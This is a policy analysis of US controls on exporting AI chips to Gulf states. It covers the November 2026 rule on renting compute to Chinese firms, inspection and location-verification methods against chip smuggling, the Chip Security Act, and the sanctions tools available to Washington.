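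KAUST's supercomputer, Shaheen III, has 2,800 Grace Hopper chips, each containing a processor about as fast as an H100, so its TPP is roughly 44 million. The university would have to give Chinese companies access to more than a quarter of that capacity to reach the threshold. The collaboration that caused concern in 2023 was with a university and a research institute in Shenzhen, and it isn't obvious that the control would cover either. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering "companies", while Wiley Rein writes of "an entity". KAUST must in any case meet the conditions of its own licence.

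### Why are no Gulf states among the five new countries?

The other main part of the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the operator's customers are. BIS says in the rule that these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, quotes a stronger phrase, "unacceptable risk of diversion".

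Adding Gulf states to the new list would have changed little, because most buyers there already needed a licence. The November rule formally restored that requirement for countries on the missile list when it removed the AI Diffusion Rule. In the five countries on the new list, most buyers had needed no licence. The Gulf states' omission therefore does not show that BIS considers them safer.

Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear in US smuggling cases, and people in the trade have named Indonesia as a source of chips. Brazil is harder to explain, since none of the main prosecutions involves it. One guess is that it may have more to do with renting than with smuggling.

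A few days before the announcement, The Information reported that Commerce planned to add seven countries, according to 황. The two that were not on the announced list were Norway and South Africa. Norway is in Country Group A:5, so officials were evidently willing to consider restrictions on a close partner. The reported draft did not include a Gulf state either.

The new requirement has an exception for American companies. A data centre operator headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports. The exception does not seem to cover Saudi Arabia, so Microsoft could install GB300s in Malaysia without a licence but would need one in Riyadh.

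Oddly, BIS asks more on paper of Microsoft in Johor, Malaysia, than of G42, a foreign company in Abu Dhabi. It requires a monthly report on chips for an American company in Malaysia, but the July rule requires no such report for chips sold to G42.

### Does the rule bind Emirati companies that need no licence?

The November control, § 744.24, appears to apply even to companies on the UAE's approved list. The July exemption removed a requirement that applied to chips going to the UAE, but the November control depends on how a data centre uses the chips, anywhere in the world. The accounts of § 744.24 describe no exemption for companies on the list.

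Suppose Core42 orders 5,000 GB300 modules and tells the seller that it will rent 500 of them to ByteDance for training. Those 500 together have a TPP of 60 million, five times the threshold. Because the seller knows about this use, it needs a licence, even though it could have sold Core42 the same modules for Emirati customers without one.

If Core42 says nothing about ByteDance and signs the contract a year later, Core42 itself would need a licence for the transfer, because it would be changing the use of chips it already has. If it had signed before 19 November 2026, it would have until 17 February 2027 to apply and get an answer.

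The approved American companies are in the same position. The exception for American operators in Malaysia and the other four countries applies to the licence requirement for those destinations, and does not appear to lift the control on large services to Chinese companies. Oracle would need a licence to rent ByteDance those 500 modules in an Abu Dhabi data centre.

The July exemption applies only if "every end user" of the chips is approved, and ByteDance is not. This condition probably doesn't bar G42 from renting chips to Chinese customers, because it is more natural to treat G42 as the end user and leave rentals to the November control. If renting a chip made a customer its end user, G42 would lose its exemption as soon as it sold cloud services to a hospital in Dubai, which isn't on the approved list either, and BIS can hardly have meant that.

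On that reading, G42 can rent Chinese companies up to 12 million TPP of its newly bought chips without a licence. Its contract with Microsoft and the terms of earlier licences may restrict the rental of other chips. The November control appears to be the first published limit on serving Chinese customers with new chips that G42 buys for itself. At least on paper, it is now easier to rent a small amount of computing power to Chinese companies from Abu Dhabi than from a locally owned data centre in Malaysia, because the Malaysian centre will need a licence for its next chips, and that licence can restrict service to even a single Chinese customer.

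The control will also be harder to supervise in the UAE, because BIS no longer receives a routine application that would let it ask G42 whom it intends to serve. The rule binds G42 like anyone else, but BIS relies on G42 and its suppliers to notice when it applies.

### Knowledge and due diligence

One common complaint about such rules stems from that reliance. A server maker in California can ask an operator in Abu Dhabi about its customers, but it cannot inspect their contracts and is unlikely to learn what they will want in two years. Those customers may also resell computing power. Sellers will reasonably want to know how much they must ask before a court would accept a claim of ignorance.

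BIS can partly address this because its long-standing definition of "knowledge" already covers sellers who avoid asking questions. In a passage that Johnson quotes, the rule also calls for chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the countries of concern.

That goes further than the headquarters test and may add to the uncertainty. For example, an AI start-up might have its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company, but be 30% owned by a Chinese investment fund. It would pass the headquarters test, so its computing should not count towards the 12 million TPP. Yet the operator is supposed to look for the Chinese stake and, once it finds it, must decide whether the Singapore office is genuine. Cautious operators will probably turn such customers away, while others will accept them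 and keep a record of the checks they made.

### Can a customer split the work?

A Chinese company that wants more than 12 million TPP could rent less than that from each of several unconnected operators. Ten data centres could each provide 700 H100s, or 7,000 in total, without any of them exceeding the threshold. The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres, but these ten would share only a customer.

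This matters more for training a large model than for running one. Chips that train a model have to exchange results constantly, so developers put them in one place with very fast connections. Ten clusters of 700 chips are a poor substitute for one of 7,000. Once the model is trained, each copy needs only a few chips and can answer users without exchanging data with the others, so a company can spread copies around the world and lose almost nothing.

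BIS wrote that it wanted to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The threshold is fairly sensible by that standard, because it restricts large training runs most. But some training is now easier to split across sites. Developers improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the results, and separate clusters can generate the attempts. If the customer's own software coordinated ten sites, someone would have to decide whether that made them "linked". The definition covers digital links, but it is hard to see how an operator could know that a customer had connected the operator's machines to those of an unrelated company.

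Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese and other D:5 customers from the rest. This could help them comply by making the total easier to measure, or it could let them keep several services just below the threshold. The firm identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for public comment.

### Were the old contracts legal?

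The rule also contains statements about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". For years, operators who rented chips to Chinese customers could point to BIS's opinions. If BIS now maintains that some of those arrangements already needed a licence, the operators could face penalties for conduct they had good reason to think lawful.

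BIS described the changes as a "logical extension" of the existing licence requirement for chips sent to Chinese firms. That is fair as policy, since it makes little sense to stop ByteDance from buying a chip in Singapore while letting it rent the same chip there. But the phrase understates the legal change. Wiley Rein says the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it, which suggests that BIS had previously excluded some rentals that the rule now covers.

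BIS gave existing operators 90 days to get a licence and threatened future restrictions if they did not, which would be oddly lenient if their services had been illegal from the start. However, some projects may have broken other rules, for example if a Chinese company secretly owned the data centre or the operator had lied in a licence application. The 2009 opinion would not protect those projects.

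### Who wrote it?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The announcement came during a public quarrel. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Associated Press. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), described Commerce as "scrambling" to show that it was cracking down. Given this quarrel, the line about authorship could be read as a rebuke to Commerce, or as Commerce disowning the result.

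It may also be exaggerated. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported days earlier, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was completing the rule. 황 adds that Commerce was consulting other agencies. Perhaps the Treasury and the council rewrote a Commerce draft.

Who wrote the rule does not affect its validity, because BIS issued it under its own legal authority. But BIS has to interpret the text, answer companies' questions and decide on licences, and officials who did not choose the wording may be slow to explain it and less keen to enforce it.

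A related complaint is that BIS acted too hastily by issuing an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. There is a case for acting quickly here, because a long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and operators time to stock up on chips. China's Commerce Ministry objected on other grounds and warned of countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

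Companies can comment until 19 January 2027. Existing operators need a licence by 17 February, so they will probably have to apply before BIS has answered the comments about who needs one.

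## Can anyone check that chips sold to the Gulf stay there?

Inspectors could check fairly reliably whether a large Gulf data centre still has its chips, because the chips fill a few known buildings. A quick enough reply to a message sent to a chip in Abu Dhabi could also prove that the chip is not in China. Traders who handle a few servers at a time are much harder to follow. The main gap for large sites is that the published terms of G42's July 2026 exemption do not require it to accept inspections. BIS also has few officers abroad to carry them out.

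### How an end-use check works

In an end-use check, US officials visit a company to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter declared and that the company is using it as declared. BIS makes some checks before it grants a licence, to see whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible need for the goods, and others after delivery. Export control officers posted to US embassies and consulates do much of this work, along with embassy commercial staff and agents who travel from the United States. They need the company's cooperation and usually the host government's. If BIS cannot complete a check, it can put the company on its Unverified List, a public warning to exporters.

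*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out how to inspect a data centre. The operator first hands over its licence, shipping records, a map of the racks and a list of serial numbers, and names the staff who will meet the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors look for a random sample of the listed chips, compare the serial numbers with those reported to BIS, take photographs and write up any discrepancies.

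Inspectors can detect that many chips are missing by checking a fairly small sample. If 10% of the chips are gone and inspectors look for 30 chosen at random, the chance that all 30 are there is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so they would notice about 96% of the time, however big the site. If only 1% are gone, they would notice 26% of the time with the same sample, and would need to look for about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of noticing.

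All this depends on a reliable list. BIS's licence and export records show what companies have shipped over time, but not what is at a site today. Data centres in the validated end-user programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but Avellar and Grunewald note that the ordinary record-keeping rules don't require such logs. G42's exemption makes the problem worse because its suppliers no longer file licence applications for its chips. A server shipped straight from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi doesn't generate a US export filing either. Unless G42 or its suppliers have privately agreed to report these purchases, BIS may have no list of its own to check against.

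### How much checking can BIS do?

BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2024. The one in Dubai covers the UAE and other countries in the region. In the early 2020s BIS completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide, on controlled goods from machine tools to aircraft parts. AI chips are a small part of that work.

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year. That would fund the whole bureau, including staff who write rules and process licences, so it isn't comparable with the $55 million BIS had for export enforcement in 2024. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full request would not close the gap between BIS's duties and its resources, and they also blame the bureau's outdated technology.

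Besides visits, BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and companies' own admissions to find diversion, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in an interview by Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?* These methods have produced prosecutions, but they depend on someone noticing something odd. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

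The shortage of officers matters less for checking the Gulf's biggest buyers than these figures suggest. One officer could visit a handful of large data centres several times a year, but could not visit every electronics trader in Dubai that often.

### The dummy servers

The Super Micro case shows how an inspection can fail. Prosecutors allege that the defendants showed an inspector non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. The replicas carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

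Matching serial numbers would catch a cruder fraud, such as a warehouse full of the wrong servers, but it might have missed this one if the stickers carried the right numbers. A better test is to switch on a random sample and have each chip sign a message with its secret cryptographic key. Modern AI chips contain such a key and can sign without revealing it, while a dummy has no key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and signatures as confirmation, which takes longer. They also want inspectors to check the identity of everyone they meet against the names submitted beforehand.

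Surprise visits would help too, since it takes time to fill a warehouse with replicas. Video inspections are cheaper than visits but easier to fake, particularly now that AI can generate convincing live footage. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack.

Inspections also miss places that nobody has declared. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1990s partly because it then relied on inspecting declared facilities. Similarly, a data centre in Abu Dhabi could pass every inspection while a trader in Dubai sent servers to China from a warehouse that BIS did not know about.

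### Who audits the Gulf's operators?

The large operators have made several promises, including G42's to Microsoft and KAUST's about access to its supercomputer. G42 added its own assurance framework in February 2026.

Such promises are much more credible if an outsider checks them. BIS can do this itself or require the exporter to do it as a condition of a licence. Microsoft has a contractual interest in G42's conduct, and Nvidia has sent staff to inspect customers' sites. An independent auditor could also do this, but BIS has no system for accrediting auditors, so an operator that hires one today chooses and pays an auditor BIS has not approved. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors need a licence and can lose it.

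Avellar and Grunewald favour accredited auditors because BIS could extend its oversight without hiring many more officials. This seems sensible for the Gulf, provided the auditors report to BIS as well as to the operator. Otherwise, an audit could find that chips are missing and the US government might never learn of it.

### Large data centres and small resellers

The chips that Commerce approved for G42 in November 2025 would be easy to count. At 72 processors per rack, 35,000 would fill about 486 racks, or twice that if the approval counted two-processor modules. Each rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, so an operator that had secretly sold half the racks would also have to explain a large drop in its electricity use.

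Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, played down smuggling in May 2025, saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointing out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. That weight makes a rack hard to steal, but an owner who wants to sell it can move it by lorry. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

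Counting chips can work even at a very large company. When Nvidia counted the chips at Megaspeed, some were missing. That didn't prove diversion, but it gave investigators a specific question to ask the company.

Resold chips are much harder to count. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers, which may sell to distributors. The few major distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing every chip through this network isn't feasible. Forged documents can also hide a diversion from anyone who checks only the paperwork.

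Most traders in the Gulf still need a licence, so BIS at least knows who they are, but they don't need one when they buy on G42's behalf. The obvious way to check those purchases is to compare what suppliers say they sold for G42 with what G42 says it received. This could be done without a site visit, but no published rule requires anyone to do it.

Another idea is to require an owner to send a randomly chosen chip to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip in Shenzhen probably would not reach Abu Dhabi in time. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and argue that it would barely disrupt data centres, since they already replace faulty chips. But CSET's researchers judge that mail-in inspections are not secure enough. The idea seems better suited to a small firm with a few older servers than to a data centre full of densely packed racks, although small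 firms have fewer spares.

US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can expose a particular smuggling ring, but they track only suspect shipments, so BIS could not use them to learn where most chips are.

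### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification uses the chip's secret key and the speed of light. The most studied version works as follows.

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number was unpredictable.
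4. The landmark measures how long the exchange took and works out the farthest the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds (ms), the chip can be at most 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. These effects can only make the chip look farther away than it is.

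A reply that takes 70 ms could come from a chip in China or from one in Dubai on a congested network. The test can therefore show that a chip is not in China, but a slow reply is only a reason to investigate.

GPS would be more precise but is easier to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS found that software alone could probably verify the location of existing chips at fairly low cost.

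### Telling Abu Dhabi from Shenzhen

Distance makes the Gulf a relatively easy place to use this method. The table assumes a landmark in Abu Dhabi and a straight cable, so real replies would be slower.

| Chip's location | Approximate distance from Abu Dhabi | Fastest possible reply through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai | 120 km | 1.2 ms |
| Shiraz, Iran | 600 km | 6 ms |
| Riyadh | 780 km | 8 ms |
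| China's western border | 2,400 km | 24 ms |
| Shenzhen | 6,000 km | 60 ms |

With a limit of 10 ms, a chip in the UAE on a good connection should pass easily, and no chip in China could pass over a fibre connection. Light travels about 50% faster through air or space than through fibre, so a chain of microwave or laser links could extend the range to about 1,500 km, still well short of China. Parts of Southeast Asia are much harder because they are closer to China. Northern Vietnam borders it, so a difference of a few milliseconds could matter.

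The same test would not distinguish the UAE from Iran, which is also under a US arms embargo. Telling the two apart would require several landmarks and much tighter time limits.

Network delays also vary, so the time limit has to be loose enough for a chip that hasn't been moved to pass when the network is slow. A smuggler can exploit that slack by leaving a computer in Abu Dhabi that forwards each challenge to a chip elsewhere. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each millisecond of slack allows the chip to be about 100 km farther away. In their simulation of an ordinary 5G mobile connection, the slack was 39 ms, enough to hide a chip about 3,900 km away. That would reach western China, but not Shenzhen.

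Their own design would put a 5G radio in the same package as the chip and use a faster type of connection. In simulation, this cut the timing slack to 2.6 ms, which corresponds to about 260 km. But the design would need new hardware, and the Gulf is far enough from China that most purposes don't require such precision.

### What location verification would miss

The method has several weaknesses, even over long distances. A chip can't respond until it is installed, so a smuggler could divert it before then. Someone who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could use another computer to respond in its place.

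The simplest way to evade a location check is to keep the diverted chip offline. Many chips that haven't been diverted will also fail to respond because they are broken, in storage or awaiting installation. BIS would need to know which chips should be responding, and someone would have to explain the ones that didn't. This is one reason many proposals include a central register of chips and their owners.

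Even so, CSET's researchers found timed messages more promising than the alternatives. They assessed whether five broad approaches were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and timed messages met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios with different assumptions, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages did. The researchers still see inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result.

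Inspections may compare better with timed messages in the Gulf, where so many chips are in a few places. Visiting one site with 35,000 chips costs much less per chip than visiting a thousand sites with 35 each. It would make sense to use timed messages routinely and send an inspector when a group of chips stops responding.

### Nvidia's software

Nvidia already has some of the technology. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia is also developing a timed test that uses its own servers. The test is due to appear first on Blackwell chips, and researchers have built a rudimentary version of it for the H100.

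However, Fleet Intelligence is optional and runs under the operator's control. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator diverting chips could leave it off or remove it. It may help a company find equipment that its own staff have stolen, but it offers much less protection when the company itself is diverting chips.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet the requirements of the Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said Nvidia had never put anything in writing. The company did not respond to requests for comment.

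### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Infeasible" is hard to defend as a description of the basic idea, given the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own plans. "Untested" is fairer, since nobody seems to have shown that the method works on a large scale against owners trying to defeat it.

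Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Even ten times those amounts would be small for an industry whose customers spend billions of dollars on a single project.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a location means little without context. The first point matters less here because chips could report their location once a day or once a week. The second is right, because if G42 rented chips in Abu Dhabi to ByteDance, every chip would pass a location check. To catch that, BIS would need to examine how much computing power operators provide to each customer, which Avellar and Grunewald expect to be more intrusive and less effective than checking location.

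Foreign buyers may also worry that a location check could give the US government access to their systems. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether embedded controls would preserve global trust in American technology. A chip can send a timed reply without revealing what it is computing, but buyers would have to trust that the software did nothing else. An independent review of the code might reassure them more than a promise from Nvidia or the US government.

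CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that verification would let American companies sell more chips abroad, because BIS would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. The argument fits the Gulf quite well, because Washington has already decided to sell large numbers of chips there, and verification would give it some assurance that they stay there without requiring it to reconsider the sales.

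### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect diversion. Republican Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment added urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

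In December congressional leaders agreed to attach this bill to the annual defence bill, along with two others on chip exports. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) says the text released on 8 December includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. The defence bill is not yet law, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

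Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a version of the requirement in June, though negotiators may have changed it since. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Commerce Department study the options and issue a final rule within a year. The rule could vary by region and company, and could accept on-site audits, timed messages, periodic statements from a trusted company or some other reliable method. The amendment would not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch", changes to hardware or anything that seriously weakened a chip's cybersecurity. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

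Supporters of stricter controls have complained that this is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal experience, notes that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise ones, and that the original deadline was 180 days. Both criticisms seem fair, particularly after the dummy servers. The June version also weakened the duty to report problems. The March version said the final rule must require companies to tell BIS when they could not confirm a chip was still in a permitted place, whereas the June version said only that it "may".

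The requirement would apply to chips exported to any foreign country, and the June text makes no exception for buyers that don't need a licence. It would therefore cover new sales to G42 and restore some of the oversight that BIS gave up in July. But if the bill became law in December 2026, the final rule might not arrive until December 2027. Chips already installed in Abu Dhabi would not need the new safeguards unless someone re-exported or transferred them. Nvidia could offer the software as an update for those chips, but G42 would have to install it.

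Commerce could also rely on companies' own statements. The June text allows this for companies headquartered in the United States, and for others that Commerce considers reliable, if they keep continuous and secure control of the chips. Microsoft could probably qualify for its data centres in the UAE. G42 might qualify too if it moved its headquarters to the United States or persuaded Commerce that it was reliable. It could then certify its own chips without an outside inspection.

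## What further measures could Washington take against traders, companies or countries?

The Chip Security Act would help BIS find diverted chips. Washington already has most of the legal powers it would need to punish whoever diverted them, and few of those powers require the proof a criminal court would demand. But each measure needs a target, and nobody has publicly identified a Gulf company that sent AI chips to China.

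### Prosecuting the people involved

The Export Control Reform Act makes a wilful violation a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Justice Department decides whom to charge, usually after an investigation by BIS or Homeland Security agents. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

That is why they value private messages highly. Court records from the failed Thai scheme include a chat in which one defendant allegedly proposed advertising for partners to move Nvidia chips to China. According to Gerut, another replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." He allegedly added that nobody could use their chat as evidence.

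A trader in Dubai who buys from Taiwan and sells to Shenzhen may leave no such trail in the United States. He would also be hard to arrest, since the US has long lacked an extradition treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia. An indictment could still keep him from travelling to countries that extradite to the US, and it would warn his suppliers. In September 2008 prosecutors in Miami charged Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai company, its manager and others over American electronics that went to Iran.

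BIS can also fine a company without a criminal case or proof that the company meant to break the law. The maximum fine is twice the value of the goods. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, paid the maximum of $252 million in February 2026 for $126 million of shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*. In June the German company Bosch agreed to a $36 million penalty for supplying Huawei with sensors and software made outside the United States. The foreign direct product rule covered those products, as it covers an H100 from Taiwan.

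The Bosch case is a useful precedent for the Gulf because neither the company nor the goods were American. But Bosch reported itself and has a large American business to protect, whereas a small trader in Dubai could ignore a fine.

Fines over AI chip exports also remain rare. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology sent to China, by Gerut's count. At least $347 million of that came from Applied Materials and Cadence, which makes chip design software.

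### Putting a trader on the Entity List

Washington could add a trader to the Entity List, which would make it hard for the trader to get controlled American goods from a seller in any country. Section 1754 of the Export Control Reform Act authorises a list of foreign persons who threaten US national security or foreign policy.

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides by majority vote. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". Customs records or an intelligence report could meet that standard even if they fell far short of proving a crime. The committee does not have to give the company a hearing first, but the company can appeal afterwards.

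BIS has used the list against Emirati companies. In March 2025 it added 80 organisations from the UAE, China, Iran, South Africa and elsewhere, according to its announcement, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). The additions had several aims, so an Emirati company's inclusion is not evidence that it smuggled chips.

The main weakness of listing is that a trader can form another company. To address this, in September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) automatically extended each listing to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended the change that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, a listed Dubai trader could order servers through a new, unlisted subsidiary. A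 supplier who knew that the subsidiary was buying for its parent would still be breaking the law, but one who checked only the list would not find the subsidiary there. The ownership rule will not help much if the trader registers the new company in a relative's name.

G42 could not disappear in this way. Its data centres are in known locations, and it needs spare parts and new chips from companies that obey US law. Listing it would probably stop its growth, so the threat is a credible deterrent but officials are reluctant to carry it out.

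When BIS expects a violation soon, it can issue a temporary denial order, which bans a company from taking part in transactions involving US-controlled goods for up to 180 days. BIS can renew the order, and has kept one on Mahan Air, an Iranian airline, since 2008. In 2015 it extended that order to Bahar Safwa General Trading, a Dubai company, over a deal for aircraft. Such an order would suit a case where servers had reached a Dubai warehouse and investigators had a few days to act.

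### Treasury sanctions

Treasury sanctions would cut a trader off from much more than chips. If the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blocks a company's property, most international banks will stop doing business with the company to protect their own access to dollars.

These sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad and signs an order describing who may be sanctioned. OFAC then chooses whom to sanction under that order. It can rely on classified evidence, and courts rarely overrule it.

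In March 2020 OFAC sanctioned five companies in the UAE that it said had bought Iranian petroleum products. The goods were not American and the trade took place abroad, so BIS could have done nothing about it.

No existing order seems to target people who smuggle AI chips to China. A 2005 order covers those who help spread weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them. OFAC could use that order if it connected a shipment to a missile laboratory, but applying it to a delivery to an ordinary Chinese cloud company would require a very broad reading. The president could sign a new order, perhaps building on the emergency that President Biden declared in August 2023 over China's development of AI and other advanced technologies. That declaration supports limits on American investment.

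Secondary sanctions would also threaten foreigners who do business with a sanctioned trader. President Biden used them against Russia in December 2023, when he authorised the Treasury to cut off foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Within weeks, banks in the UAE, Turkey and China reportedly became much slower to process Russian payments.

Secondary sanctions would add less for AI chips than they did for oil or for payments to Russia, because US export controls already apply to the chip wherever it goes. The sanctions would mainly threaten businesses that never handle the chips, such as a trader's bank, insurer and warehouse owner. These businesses may know very little about what the trader sells, and some would protect themselves by refusing to serve electronics traders at all.

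### Making banks and shippers look harder

BIS rules already forbid anyone to finance, store or forward a controlled item while knowing that it is involved in a violation. A freight forwarder in Dubai who knowingly repacks servers for Shenzhen in breach of the rules is liable, whoever owns them. Because liability depends on knowledge, forwarders have much less reason to investigate a suspicious shipment than to refuse one they know is illegal.

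American banks have to report suspicious transactions under the Bank Secrecy Act. Since 2022 BIS and the Treasury's financial crimes unit have asked them to flag signs of export control evasion, and in October 2024 BIS published guidance on how banks should screen customers. A bank in Dubai doesn't have to report to Washington, but it usually has an account at an American bank, which can ask about the payments that pass through it.

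The Treasury could turn some of this guidance into binding duties. For example, it might require American banks to obtain the serial numbers and final address for any server purchase above $1 million. The Treasury would have to write a regulation and consult on it, which could take a year or more, but it would not need evidence against any particular trader.

Such checks would catch the cruder schemes. A bank might well have questioned why Janford Realtor, the Florida property company, was buying AI chips. The checks would be less effective against the alleged Super Micro scheme, in which an established company placed plausible orders.

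American authorities have penalised a bank over its business in Dubai before. In 2019 London-based Standard Chartered agreed to pay them more than $900 million, mostly over transactions for Iran-related customers of its Dubai branches. The payments were in dollars and passed through New York, which gave the authorities jurisdiction. A buyer who paid in dirhams or cryptocurrency could avoid sending money through New York.

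The UAE has put a similar duty on some of its own professionals. According to PwC (2022), a 2022 circular requires certain non-financial businesses to make sure that customers who trade in dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) have the necessary permits. Under Emirati rules, that category normally includes the agents who set up companies, and they are well placed to notice a shell company. But the duty only helps with AI chips if the UAE requires a permit for them.

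### Tighter licences and caps

Even without evidence of wrongdoing, BIS can set conditions on the next licence it issues. It has already done this in the region for Microsoft's facility in the UAE and KAUST's supercomputer. The Export Control Reform Act gives Commerce wide discretion over these terms.

BIS could limit how many chips can be diverted by capping shipments to Saudi Arabia, as it does for China. Its January 2026 rule on selling H200s and similar chips to China limits shipments of each product to 50% of the volume sold to American customers, according to the Federal Register. Alternatively, BIS could release chips in batches and withhold each new batch until the operator had accounted for the last one. Losing 500 chips would then put Humain's expansion at risk. Without such a condition, BIS would have to decide whether 500 missing chips justified a sanction severe enough to stop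 the whole project.

Licence conditions bind only companies that need a licence, and G42 currently does not. If it has to apply in April 2027 to stay on the approved list, BIS could demand inventory reports in return. BIS could also remove G42 from the list before then. The July rule took effect the day BIS released it, without public consultation. According to the Federal Register, the law exempts such rules from the usual notice requirements, so BIS could presumably reverse this one just as quickly.

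Washington has withdrawn a privilege like this before. In August 2025 BIS ended an arrangement that let a few foreign chipmakers equip their factories in China without individual licences. It gave them 120 days to apply for licences and said it would approve what they needed to run their existing factories but not to expand them. The same compromise would suit a Gulf data centre quite well, because it would stop the supply of new chips while letting hospitals and ministries keep using the machines already there.

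A cap or a stricter licence is a tool for controlling large operators that want to keep doing business with Nvidia for years. Neither would affect a trader who lies about the buyer.

### Penalties on a whole country

In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that Commerce would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the new controls. Such a country could face limits on its exports to the United States, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower standing in the export control system. Commerce may also put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

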